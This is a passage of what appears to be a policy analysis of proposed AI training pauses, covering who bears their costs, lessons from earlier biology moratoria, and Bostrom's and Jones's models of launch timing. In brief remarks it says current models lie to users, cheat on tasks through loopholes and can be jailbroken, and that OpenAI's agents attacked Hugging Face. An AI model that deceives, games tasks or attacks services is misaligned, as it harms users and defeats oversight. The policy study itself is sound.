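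Applied research would stay legal. Someone who trains a model to find tumours in scans or to discover new materials could continue, and Scher and colleagues want to encourage such work. The burden would fall on the many people who study machine learning itself. Of the papers Hao and colleagues classified, 47% mainly proposed new algorithms, which they define as new designs and training methods that improve a model's performance or capabilities. Most of these papers offer small improvements, which may not be "significant" enough for the ban, but researchers would have to ask. The answer could also change, because the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately in an urgent case, and the change would last 30 days before the United States and China had to approve it.

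Developers could use only techniques from an approved list in runs above the permit threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP. An academic with a new technique, even a harmless one, couldn't test it in a $30,000 run until it was on the list, and she might struggle to get it listed without test results.

The rule against training outside monitored facilities would particularly affect open-weight developers who don't own a data centre. They can pool chips in many places over the internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained this way. This is one of the few ways independent groups could train larger models of their own, but it is also an obvious way to get around a limit on the size of chip clusters, so a treaty that relies on that limit can hardly permit it.

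If a pause halts her research, a researcher at a large company can move to another team and keep her salary, but a fourth-year doctoral student may lose her thesis. An independent researcher has no employer to reassign her, and if her reputation rests on work she is no longer allowed to publish, she has little to show the next funder.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They want the rules to be narrow but expect them to be "somewhat broad within AI". They worry about steady efficiency gains, which would undermine a fixed limit, but also about sudden jumps like the transformer and entirely different approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips. The restrictions could therefore expand to brain-inspired AI and other fields where little is happening today and much of the work is academic.

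The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts. At the rate assumed earlier, the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of only about 1.7 in six months. A government could allow for that when setting the limit, without restricting research. Over 20 years, the same rate would make any limit on training ineffective, so a pause of that length would have to slow research somehow. A moratorium on producing chips might be an exception. Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any restrictions on research, although they consider such restrictions helpful. If research were unrestricted, academics could publish what they liked, but they would pay more for scarce chips.

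### Chips in a university server room

Scher and colleagues chose the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities partly to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of chips. The limit could still affect university departments, because the draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster and measures memory as well as speed. A department could keep about 50 A100s if only speed counted, but the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows only 16 of the larger, 80-gigabyte version. Five researchers with four of these chips each would have to register them if they shared a server room.

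Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters like this one to larger, monitored data centres, where the owners could use them remotely. They don't consider this overly onerous, because people already rent computing power that way. They are probably right about many academics, but someone would have to pay for the move and the space. Even moving a chip to another building would require 14 days' notice and prior approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

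A pause would also burden some scientists who don't work on AI. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster to be monitored, and universities use supercomputers to model the climate, galaxies and the behaviour of molecules. To prevent secret AI training, inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips or the numerical precision of their calculations. A climate model that runs on hundreds of chips needs fast connections. If inspectors couldn't tell what a machine was doing, its owners would have to switch it off. Inspectors could set different terms for different facilities, so a weather service might get easier terms than a former AI laboratory, but it would have to negotiate them.

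Lower limits would make these problems worse. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured the computing power needed for some ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training a product recommendation system. Each needed more than any of the online scams and disinformation campaigns simulated in the same study. A limit low enough to prevent those scams and campaigns would therefore also block these ordinary uses, and Puri concludes that simply lowering the thresholds would significantly disrupt academic and business work.

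That comparison is about access to computing in general, so it applies more to limits on chips than to a ban on large training runs. The MIRI draft also lets officials exempt medical technology and self-driving cars, but an exemption helps only those who know about it and have time to apply. Scher and colleagues also say the chip limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

### Watching the people who know how

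Research is harder to track than chips, so a ban on it would also require some monitoring of researchers. The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on similar ones, and track where they are employed. Each country would also set up an agency to stay in touch with these researchers and punish violations. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking key researchers, though monitoring what they do on their computers would take more effort.

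How much monitoring would affect academics depends on how many researchers the authorities watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Watching only these employees would hardly affect academics. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and if the authorities watched all of them, more than nine in ten of the people watched would work outside the leading companies.

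Monitoring is also less efficient outside large companies. One auditor inside a company can follow the work of hundreds of people, while the academic papers in Hao and colleagues' collection came from 611 institutions. The authorities would have to monitor many academics one by one, or rely on universities to report on their own staff. The draft aims for non-invasive methods and offers protection and asylum to people who report violations. Even so, a researcher might avoid a legal topic because it would put her on a list, and the monitoring could continue after she left the field.

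The number of people who would have to be monitored is also an argument against broad restrictions. If only a few hundred researchers can build a frontier model, monitoring everyone who publishes on language models would be much more intrusive and perhaps not much safer. But someone outside that group might invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

### An end to new open-weight models

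A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model can switch the model off or add a filter, but neither works once it has published the weights, because other people have copies and can remove the filter. Barnett and colleagues therefore consider limits on open release essential to most of the plans for a halt that they examined.

Even rules that don't mention open weights could end their release. Under Amodei's preferred law, a closed company above the capability limit could show that it had adequate safeguards by filtering requests and banning suspicious customers. An open-weight developer above the limit would have no equivalent safeguard, at least with today's methods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. If the law set the limit at today's frontier and covered open-weight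 developers, they might have to stop publishing their best models in about four months, while their closed competitors could continue.

As described in its early summary, the Sanders–Casar bill would have a similar effect, because it would also ban systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. Open-weight developers would have to answer for changes that anyone with a copy might make, while a company that keeps its weights secret can control who modifies its model.

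Existing open-weight models would mostly remain available. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can take back the ones already public. Their draft would instead cap further training of existing models at $10^{23}$ FLOP. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that allows about 240 billion tokens of extra training, costing around $225,000. Hardly any academic project would come near this cap, although runs costing more than about $22,500 would need a permit.

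A pause would deprive researchers of models that would otherwise have been released. How much they lose depends mostly on whether the companies also stop, and a partial pause could be considerably worse for academics, independent researchers and open-weight developers than a complete one. If all frontier training stops for two years, the best open-weight model stays about four months behind the best closed one and remains worth studying. If open releases stop while the companies continue, the gap grows to about 28 months. Academics would then be studying outdated models, and would have to rely on whatever access to newer ones the companies chose to sell them.

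### Forms and permits

Researchers at small institutions already do much of their own paperwork. Allen and Taufer, writing about research grants, observe that when a university has too few administrators, the work falls on the researchers, leaving them short of time. The same applies to paperwork created by AI rules.

Under the MIRI draft, applicants for a training permit would have to submit all the training code and give officials access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. If the application took 80 hours of work at $60 an hour, it would add $4,800, or 22%, to the cost of a $22,000 run just above the permit threshold, but only about 0.2% to the cost of a run a hundred times as large. A university group in a remote town would probably also wait longer for the inspectors.

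This burden is easier to avoid than the others. Most academics would stay below the draft's permit threshold, and Amodei's law wouldn't cover them. Small groups would face serious costs if a law banned systems based on what they can do. A two-person team would have to test its model for dangerous abilities before it knew whether the law applied, and good tests may cost more than the model.

### What these groups could gain

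Outside researchers would probably benefit most from the extra time. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier and a typical project takes another four, academics finish their study about eight months behind, even before peer review. By then, the companies may have replaced the model with one that behaves differently. A pause in training would give outsiders a chance to catch up, repeat each other's experiments and study a model for longer than models now stay on the market.

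A pause would also narrow the gap between academia and industry, though it wouldn't give academics any more computing power. If a university group can spend $22,000 on a training run, a company that spends $670 million, as in the invented frontier run from earlier, is spending about 30,000 times as much. Under the MIRI draft's limit, the company could spend only about $2.2 million on a new run, or 100 times as much as the group. This would help academics who compete with companies for attention and publications, but not those who need a better model to answer their research questions.

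The hardware gap would take longer to close. If companies stopped buying chips and universities' computing capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gap would still take almost 11 years to close. No proposal goes that far, and a freeze on chips would slow universities too.

Independent researchers could also find work as the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit and Amodei wants the law to require. But this demand depends on development slowing rather than stopping, because without new models evaluators would run out of work once they had examined the existing ones. A treaty like MIRI's would mainly need people to inspect chips and review training code. Some evaluators would also give up part of their independence, since working under a confidentiality agreement may let them learn more about a model than they could from outside but publish less of what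 they learn. Universities could lose staff to these jobs because companies and regulators can usually pay more.

### Does safety research need better models?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a pause would help or hinder their work. The answer depends on whether they can learn what they need from existing models, since a pause would give them more time to study those but keep them from studying more capable ones.

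Some people argue that safety research needs frontier models because some problems don't exist in weaker ones. A model that can't plan several steps ahead can't carry out an elaborate deception, so researchers can't use it to test methods for detecting one. Amodei raised this objection to the pause proposed in 2023. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, lend it some support when they write that far harder alignment problems will probably appear only in much more advanced systems. Researchers might spend ten years perfecting methods on today's models and discover, when the pause ends, that the methods fail on the next generation. Better models could also do some of the research themselves, which is a major aim of Anthropic's alignment team.

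The best reply is that researchers already have plenty of unsolved problems. Today's models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks by exploiting loopholes, and people can still trick them into answering requests they should refuse. Nobody can reliably explain from a model's weights why it did something. Researchers can work on all of this without a stronger model, and a method that fails on a weak model is unlikely to be safe to use on a strong one. Scher and colleagues add that the harder problems may appear in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, so building one to study it could cause the disaster the research is meant to prevent. They are also sceptical of leaving the research to AI, because researchers may have no good grounds to trust a model strong enough to solve the problem.

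For a pause of a year or two, the second argument seems stronger. Researchers no longer have to wait for models that misbehave in serious ways, because OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face. The first argument gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because the easier discoveries run out and nobody can check whether the results carry over to better models. It might then make sense to allow a few closely supervised experiments with stronger systems, and the MIRI draft lets officials approve larger training runs for safety evaluations.

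Independent safety researchers have less to lose from a pause than their colleagues at the largest developers. They have rarely had access to the internals of frontier models, so a pause would not take that away. Most of their experiments are small. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and costs around $95. They could continue these experiments under any of the limits on training.

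Restrictions on research could harm these groups more than a halt to training. Safety and capability are hard to separate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Training on human ratings, which researchers developed partly for safety, helped turn language models into successful products. The MIRI draft's exemption for safety evaluations applies to training runs, but Article VIII contains no explicit exemption for safety research. A researcher who worked out how a model learns to reason might have found both a way to detect when it deceives people and a cheaper way to train the next model. She would need an official's permission to publish either.

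## Who paid for earlier moratoria on scientific research?

Biologists have faced several halts to research, and three of them show fairly clearly who bore the cost. In 1974 scientists agreed among themselves to postpone some genetic experiments. In 2001 the US government limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and in 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses. These measures restricted laboratories, whereas the treaties against nuclear tests restricted states.

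### Recombinant DNA: seven months, then graded rules

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first type would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

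The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have kept to it. The field was tiny, its members knew one another, and a few public agencies paid for most of the work. The people who asked for the halt also gave something up. Berg had already postponed an experiment with a monkey virus, and two other signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the method that caused the concern. Most other molecular biologists could carry on as before.

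In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with containment precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. A few experiments remained off limits. The halt had lasted about seven months, and researchers soon made up the lost time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

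The guidelines burdened some researchers more than the moratorium had. They bound scientists who took NIH money, while companies could choose whether to follow them. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. The researchers had to travel to a British defence laboratory, and they came home with the gene for rat insulin because their samples were contaminated. Genentech, a start-up that Boyer had co-founded with private money, built the human gene from chemicals. This let it avoid the strictest rules and work without such a laboratory, and it succeeded first. Its method was clever and might have succeeded first even without that advantage.

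### Dangerous viruses: a one-year pause that lasted three

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Most of it is harmless, but two groups caused alarm when they made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and influenza researchers voluntarily suspended such work in 2012. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

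How strictly the pause applied to scientists depended on who funded them. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), researchers working under federal contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that some of them received what they called "cease-and-desist" letters. The White House encouraged scientists without federal funding to stop but did not require it.

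This gap was large in principle but may have had little effect at the time. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for Congress, notes that HHS funded most research of this kind. A funder that supports nearly a whole field can halt nearly all of it by withholding money.

Few people were affected. NIH first identified 18 projects, and Shea counts at least 14 institutions that received letters about them. The NIH institute that sent the letters had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later put the number of paused projects at 21, of which 10 got money through exemptions before the pause ended, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency had to find that the research was urgently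 necessary for public health or national security.

The pause could be severe for those it affected. Ralph Baric ran one of the leading coronavirus laboratories in the United States, at the University of North Carolina. In a report carried by WFDD, a local radio station, he said it took him ten seconds to realise that the pause would affect most of his projects. MERS had by then infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them, but scientists couldn't test vaccines and drugs in ordinary mice because the virus doesn't make them ill. Baric was adapting the virus to make mice ill, and the pause covered viruses that became more harmful in any mammal. He argued that the adapted virus was less able to infect human cells, but he stopped the experiments and hoped for a waiver.

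Researchers lost time and experiments more than money. HHS reports that the funds for two projects stayed within the same awards but went to other work. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, kept investigating related mutations in a system without live virus. In the same article, Paul Duprex, a microbiologist in Boston, described colleagues whose work was in limbo and who spent a great deal of time justifying it. The pause also affected Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, who had to put approved proposals on hold although the Dutch government had imposed no ban.

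The pause was to end once the government adopted a new policy. HHS had planned for a 12-month review, but the policy took 38 months, until December 2017. It required case-by-case review of the riskiest projects, and both Kawaoka and Fouchier intended to resubmit their experiments. Both had kept their laboratories, but the pause had delayed those experiments by three years. The matter was reopened when NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research under a new executive order.

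Some critics thought the government had restricted too few people. An escaped virus is equally dangerous whether public or private money paid for the research, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded experiments as well. A draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), by a working group of the government's biosecurity advisers (NSABB), similarly suggested that the government find ways to oversee all such research of concern in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it.

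### Stem cells: who could find other money

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, partly with money from a company, because federal funds were not available. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new lines.

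This was a limit on funding rather than a moratorium, and it opened a source of money that had been closed. But researchers had expected more from the previous administration, and most of the permitted cell lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for treating people.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the Bush policy reduced American research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, to gauge how much work built on each discovery. Other countries were catching up in many sciences, so a fall in the American count alone would prove little. For comparison, they also counted papers that cited 51 founding works on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research, and researchers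 could not easily switch between the two.

In simplified form, the comparison works like this. Let $s$ be the number of American stem cell papers per foreign one, and $r$ the same ratio for RNA interference. Then

$$\text{American output relative to expectation} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} / s_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{after}} / r_{\text{before}}}$$

If $s$ fell from 1 to 0.5 while $r$ fell from 1 to 0.8, American stem cell research would be at 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of its expected level, a shortfall of 37.5%. The actual model also adjusts for each founding paper's age and for differences in how often scientists cite it.

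In the main estimate, American output from 2002 to 2007 was 41% below the expected level, slightly more than the 35% to 40% that Furman and colleagues give in their abstract. The average hides a steep fall and a partial recovery. The size of the shortfall also depends on the comparison group:

| Period | Compared with RNA interference | Compared with neighbouring papers in the same journals | Compared with other stem cell research |
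|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 37% | 28%, not statistically significant |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 23% | None |

Furman and colleagues distrust the last column because researchers could move from embryonic cells to other stem cells. But such moves would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look larger, and it looks smaller. Perhaps the policy also discouraged related work in laboratories that used both kinds of cell. Or perhaps the United States was falling behind in stem cell research generally, and the comparison with RNA interference therefore overstates the damage from the policy.

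The policy may not have caused all of the early decline either. The decline began in 2001, but Bush announced his decision only in August of that year, and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suspect that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers.

The shortfall averaged about 33% at the 25 leading American research universities and about 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities were behind in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while the others had recovered only partly by 2007. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors dropped in 2001 but not afterwards, and papers by Americans alone declined more.

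Leading universities could replace federal money more easily than groups without donors. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, while the federal budget for human embryonic stem cell research was about $24 million in 2005. Even then, scientists who also had federal grants needed a physically separate laboratory for cell lines that were ineligible for federal funding. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, a private institute in California, complained that the work took time and resources from other things, and said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was "limiting my effort in this field".

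*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) was more positive. It counted papers about human embryonic stem cells directly and found no significant overall effect on American research. Between 1999 and 2010, the US share of these papers was 34%, the same as its share of RNA interference papers and slightly above its share of papers on other stem cell research.

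Both studies find an early lag and a later recovery, so they conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a bad start would barely show in their total of 1,847. Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited the founding works, including many that merely touched on the subject, and looked at each year separately. The Vakili study is better evidence on whether the United States eventually caught up, and the Furman study on how much it lost in the meantime.

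Vakili and colleagues also found large differences between states. California, Massachusetts and three other states began to fund the research in 2005 or 2006, and their output grew quickly. In states that never funded it, output fell from about 2007. Scientists in those states gained nothing from the national recovery unless they moved or found a partner elsewhere. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author, mostly from countries with permissive rules.

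### Would an AI pause follow the same pattern?

Together, the virus and stem cell cases suggest that a group's loss depends on how much of its work the rule affects and how much of that work it can replace:

$$\text{loss} = e \times (1 - r)$$

where $e$ is the affected share of the group's work and $r$ is the part of that share it can replace. Suppose a state university gets 90% of its stem cell budget from the federal government and can replace a tenth of it. It loses 81% of its work. A rich university that gets half its budget from the same source and can replace four-fifths of it loses only 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a halt through public funding is so hard on poorer groups: they depend on that funding more and can replace less of it.

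A funding pause on AI would follow the same pattern, but more extreme. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their training runs with private money, so $e$ would be close to zero for them. A university group with a federal grant might have to stop, even if it owned only four chips and had no chance of building a frontier model. None of the main proposals for an AI moratorium relies on withholding research funding.

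A compute limit reverses the order, because it stops the largest training runs first, whoever pays for them. The leading universities recovered in the stem cell case because the law let them do the same experiments with private money. A company can't avoid a compute limit this way, because the limit also covers privately funded training runs.

Frontier AI also involves much larger sums. At its rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of the 2005 federal stem cell budget in less than six hours. The $50 million that Harvard raised would cover about 7% of the $670 million frontier run in the earlier example. Donors could therefore keep a small academic project going but could not replace a frontier company that had to stop.

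But rich developers also have more ways to replace forbidden work, so a high $e$ need not mean a high loss. They can move researchers to post-training, improve smaller models or shift some work to a country outside the agreement. If a rule affected 60% of a large developer's work and the developer could replace half of that, it would lose 30%. A start-up with a single product just above a low limit might have 80% of its work affected and be able to replace only a tenth of that, so it would lose 72%. In this example, a compute limit would hurt the smaller company more, much as the funding limits did. If the limit were high, the start-up's $e$ would be zero and the large developer would bear the whole direct loss.

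Who bears the cost also depends on how long a moratorium lasts. The leading universities took two or three years to find other money and build separate laboratories. A six-month AI pause might end before even a rich company had found a good substitute for its banned training runs. Over five years, such a company could probably adapt quite well, while smaller rivals might run out of money. The largest developers could therefore bear most of the cost at first and a shrinking share later.

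Like the virus pause, the Sanders–Casar pause would end only when the government had its new rules ready. In the virus case, that took more than three times as long as planned. We can't predict the length of one delay from another. But a start-up with cash for 18 months could survive a pause of 12 months and not one of 38, whereas a company with large revenues from existing models might survive either.

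The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging of the three cases and probably the least like AI today. Scientists stopped for seven months when hardly anyone was making money from the technology, and Genentech did not yet exist. The leading AI companies have shareholders and customers, and their competitors are a few months behind. The later race to make insulin is a closer comparison because a company and a university were working towards the same product, and only the university had to follow the rules.

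## What would delay cost the public, and whom would it help?

Researchers could count the papers that American scientists didn't write under the stem cell policy, but not the patients those papers might have helped. A pause in AI presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the public might lose most from the delay of treatments that nobody has invented yet and gain most from avoiding a disaster. A catastrophe could kill a cancer patient, a young programmer, an electrician on a data-centre site and a ChatGPT subscriber alike, but they would otherwise gain or lose different things from a delay.

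### Users, workers and builders

Paying users would probably lose little at first, because most of the proposals would let them keep using existing models. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that she thinks most businesses don't use the newest models anyway and that she expects them to keep adopting AI without newer ones, though this is one executive's impression, not a survey. The subscribers who sued the largest developers fear slower improvement. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters would hardly notice the slowdown in six months, while a mathematician who needs the best model might notice within weeks.

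A delay would make some users safer. Ben Colman, who runs the security company Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that new AI capabilities appear in attacks on banks' call centres roughly three to six months after their release. He said attackers adapt within weeks, while defenders have to wait for procurement. If a bank needs a year to install a defence and a new method of attack appears every six months, the bank is always two methods behind. A one-year pause would let it catch up. Colman has an interest in saying this, since he sells to customers like banks, but the timing problem is real.

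A pause could postpone job losses for workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported, using records from a large American payroll company, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had largely kept their jobs. AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut hiring in the same period. But if AI explains much of the gap, workers at the start of their careers have the most to gain from a slowdown.

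A halt to training would only partly protect workers from automation. Suppose today's models could do 20% of the work in an office, and the employer has so far automated 5%. The employer could automate the other 15% during the pause using existing models. The pause would protect only the jobs that today's models can't automate. It would also delay any new jobs that better models might create, and nobody knows how many there would be.

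Electricians and construction workers who build AI infrastructure would lose their next contract almost at once under a freeze on data centres, whereas a halt to training would affect them only if it led companies to order fewer buildings. Many could find other work, since hospitals and factories need electricians too. A town that had counted on tax revenue from a data centre would have more trouble replacing that income.

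### A year's delay at 30 and at 80

The worst loss would fall on anyone who died during the pause of something that AI would have cured. A deliberately extreme example shows how much this depends on age. Suppose a superintelligent AI either kills everyone on arrival, with probability $p$, or ends all ordinary death the same day. Waiting a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by $\Delta$. A person who counts only their own survival, and who has a chance $q$ of dying within the year, gains from the delay if

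$$(1-q)(1-p+\Delta) > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \Delta > \frac{q(1-p)}{1-q}$$

When $p$ and $q$ are both small, this is close to $\Delta > q$, so waiting benefits the person if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than their risk of dying during the delay. If $p$ is larger, a slightly smaller reduction is enough, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

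In recent American life tables, the annual probability of death, $q$, is roughly 0.15% for a 30-year-old and 5.5% for an 80-year-old. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay benefits the 30-year-old if it lowers that risk by more than 0.12 percentage points. The 80-year-old needs a reduction of about 4.7 points, almost 40 times as much. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth in that year, from 20% to 18%, the delay leaves the 30-year-old much better off and the 80-year-old worse off.

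If research continued at that rate and each could choose the launch date, the 80-year-old would launch the AI today and the 30-year-old would wait until about age 47. By then the risk from AI would be around 3%, and another year of research would lower it by no more than that person's risk of dying during the year.

Illness has the same effect as age. For example, a 30-year-old whose cancer kills a third of patients within a year would have an 80% chance of survival without a delay. A one-year delay would lower that to at most two-thirds, even if it removed every risk from AI, so it could not be in her interest.

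These results depend heavily on the assumption that cures arrive at once. New treatments normally go through years of trials before they reach patients. If that process took ten years, more than half of today's 80-year-olds would die before it ended, with or without a pause. An early launch would expose them to the risk of catastrophe without benefiting most of them.

Patients would also lose less from a moratorium if specialised AI could find the cures. The MIRI draft, for example, would ban large general-purpose training runs but leave most medical AI legal. A pause would harm patients more if it also stopped specialised models or made chips too expensive for hospitals and drug companies.

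The example also assumes that the delay makes AI safer. If it doesn't, $\Delta$ is zero and the 30-year-old loses from waiting as well, though not by much.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is worth large risks. This surprised many readers, because he has warned about its dangers for decades. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

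He considers only people who are alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it would reduce everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, rather than never, then increases life expectancy as long as the risk $x$ of killing everyone satisfies

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

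or $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%.

The choice between now and never says little about a pause, so Bostrom adds time. The initial risk $p_0$ falls by a fraction $g$ each year as safety research advances, which makes the continuous rate of decline $r = -\ln(1-g)$. People die at a rate $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after it. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

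$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$, Bostrom gets results like these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
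| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement in safety, and if research is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. With an initial risk of 50% and no progress in safety, launching immediately is best in the basic model. But if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, never launching is best, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

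The death rate matters even more. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so his constant rate puts far too many deaths into the first years of a delay. For an initial risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in the formula lengthens the delay from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is probably somewhat below 11 years because people's risk of dying rises as they age. Even so, by Bostrom's own standard, the average person could benefit from a much longer pause than his table suggests.

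Bostrom's more elaborate models deal with when a pause should happen. He expects safety research to go fastest just after an AI capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, such an AI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year until then. Once the AI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and more slowly afterwards, and the best pause lasts 3.6 months. If people could also speed up the first five years, they would do best to skip them entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

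If Bostrom is right, the old and sick would lose a good deal of time under an early halt like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, for relatively little gain in safety. Amodei's waiting period after each large gain is closer to what Bostrom has in mind. But Bostrom is assuming how fast research moves in each stage, and the plan works only if developers recognise the dangerous stage when they reach it and stop. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had decided to slow down.

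Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date suits everybody. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. An opposing view is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so further years add little. On that view, the young have the most at stake and a longer delay is better.

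Bostrom rejects it, partly because old people don't seem to think this way. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that they value their own lives, but not evidence of how they would feel about risking other people's.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

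Superintelligence might also make people much richer, which Bostrom treats only as a better quality of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones focuses on this wealth and asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%.

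Society should keep using the AI until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when $v(c)$ has risen from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people have more to lose and less use for another dollar.

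How quickly it rises depends on a number called $\gamma$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal:

| $\gamma$ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so in all three cases society shouldn't use the AI at all.

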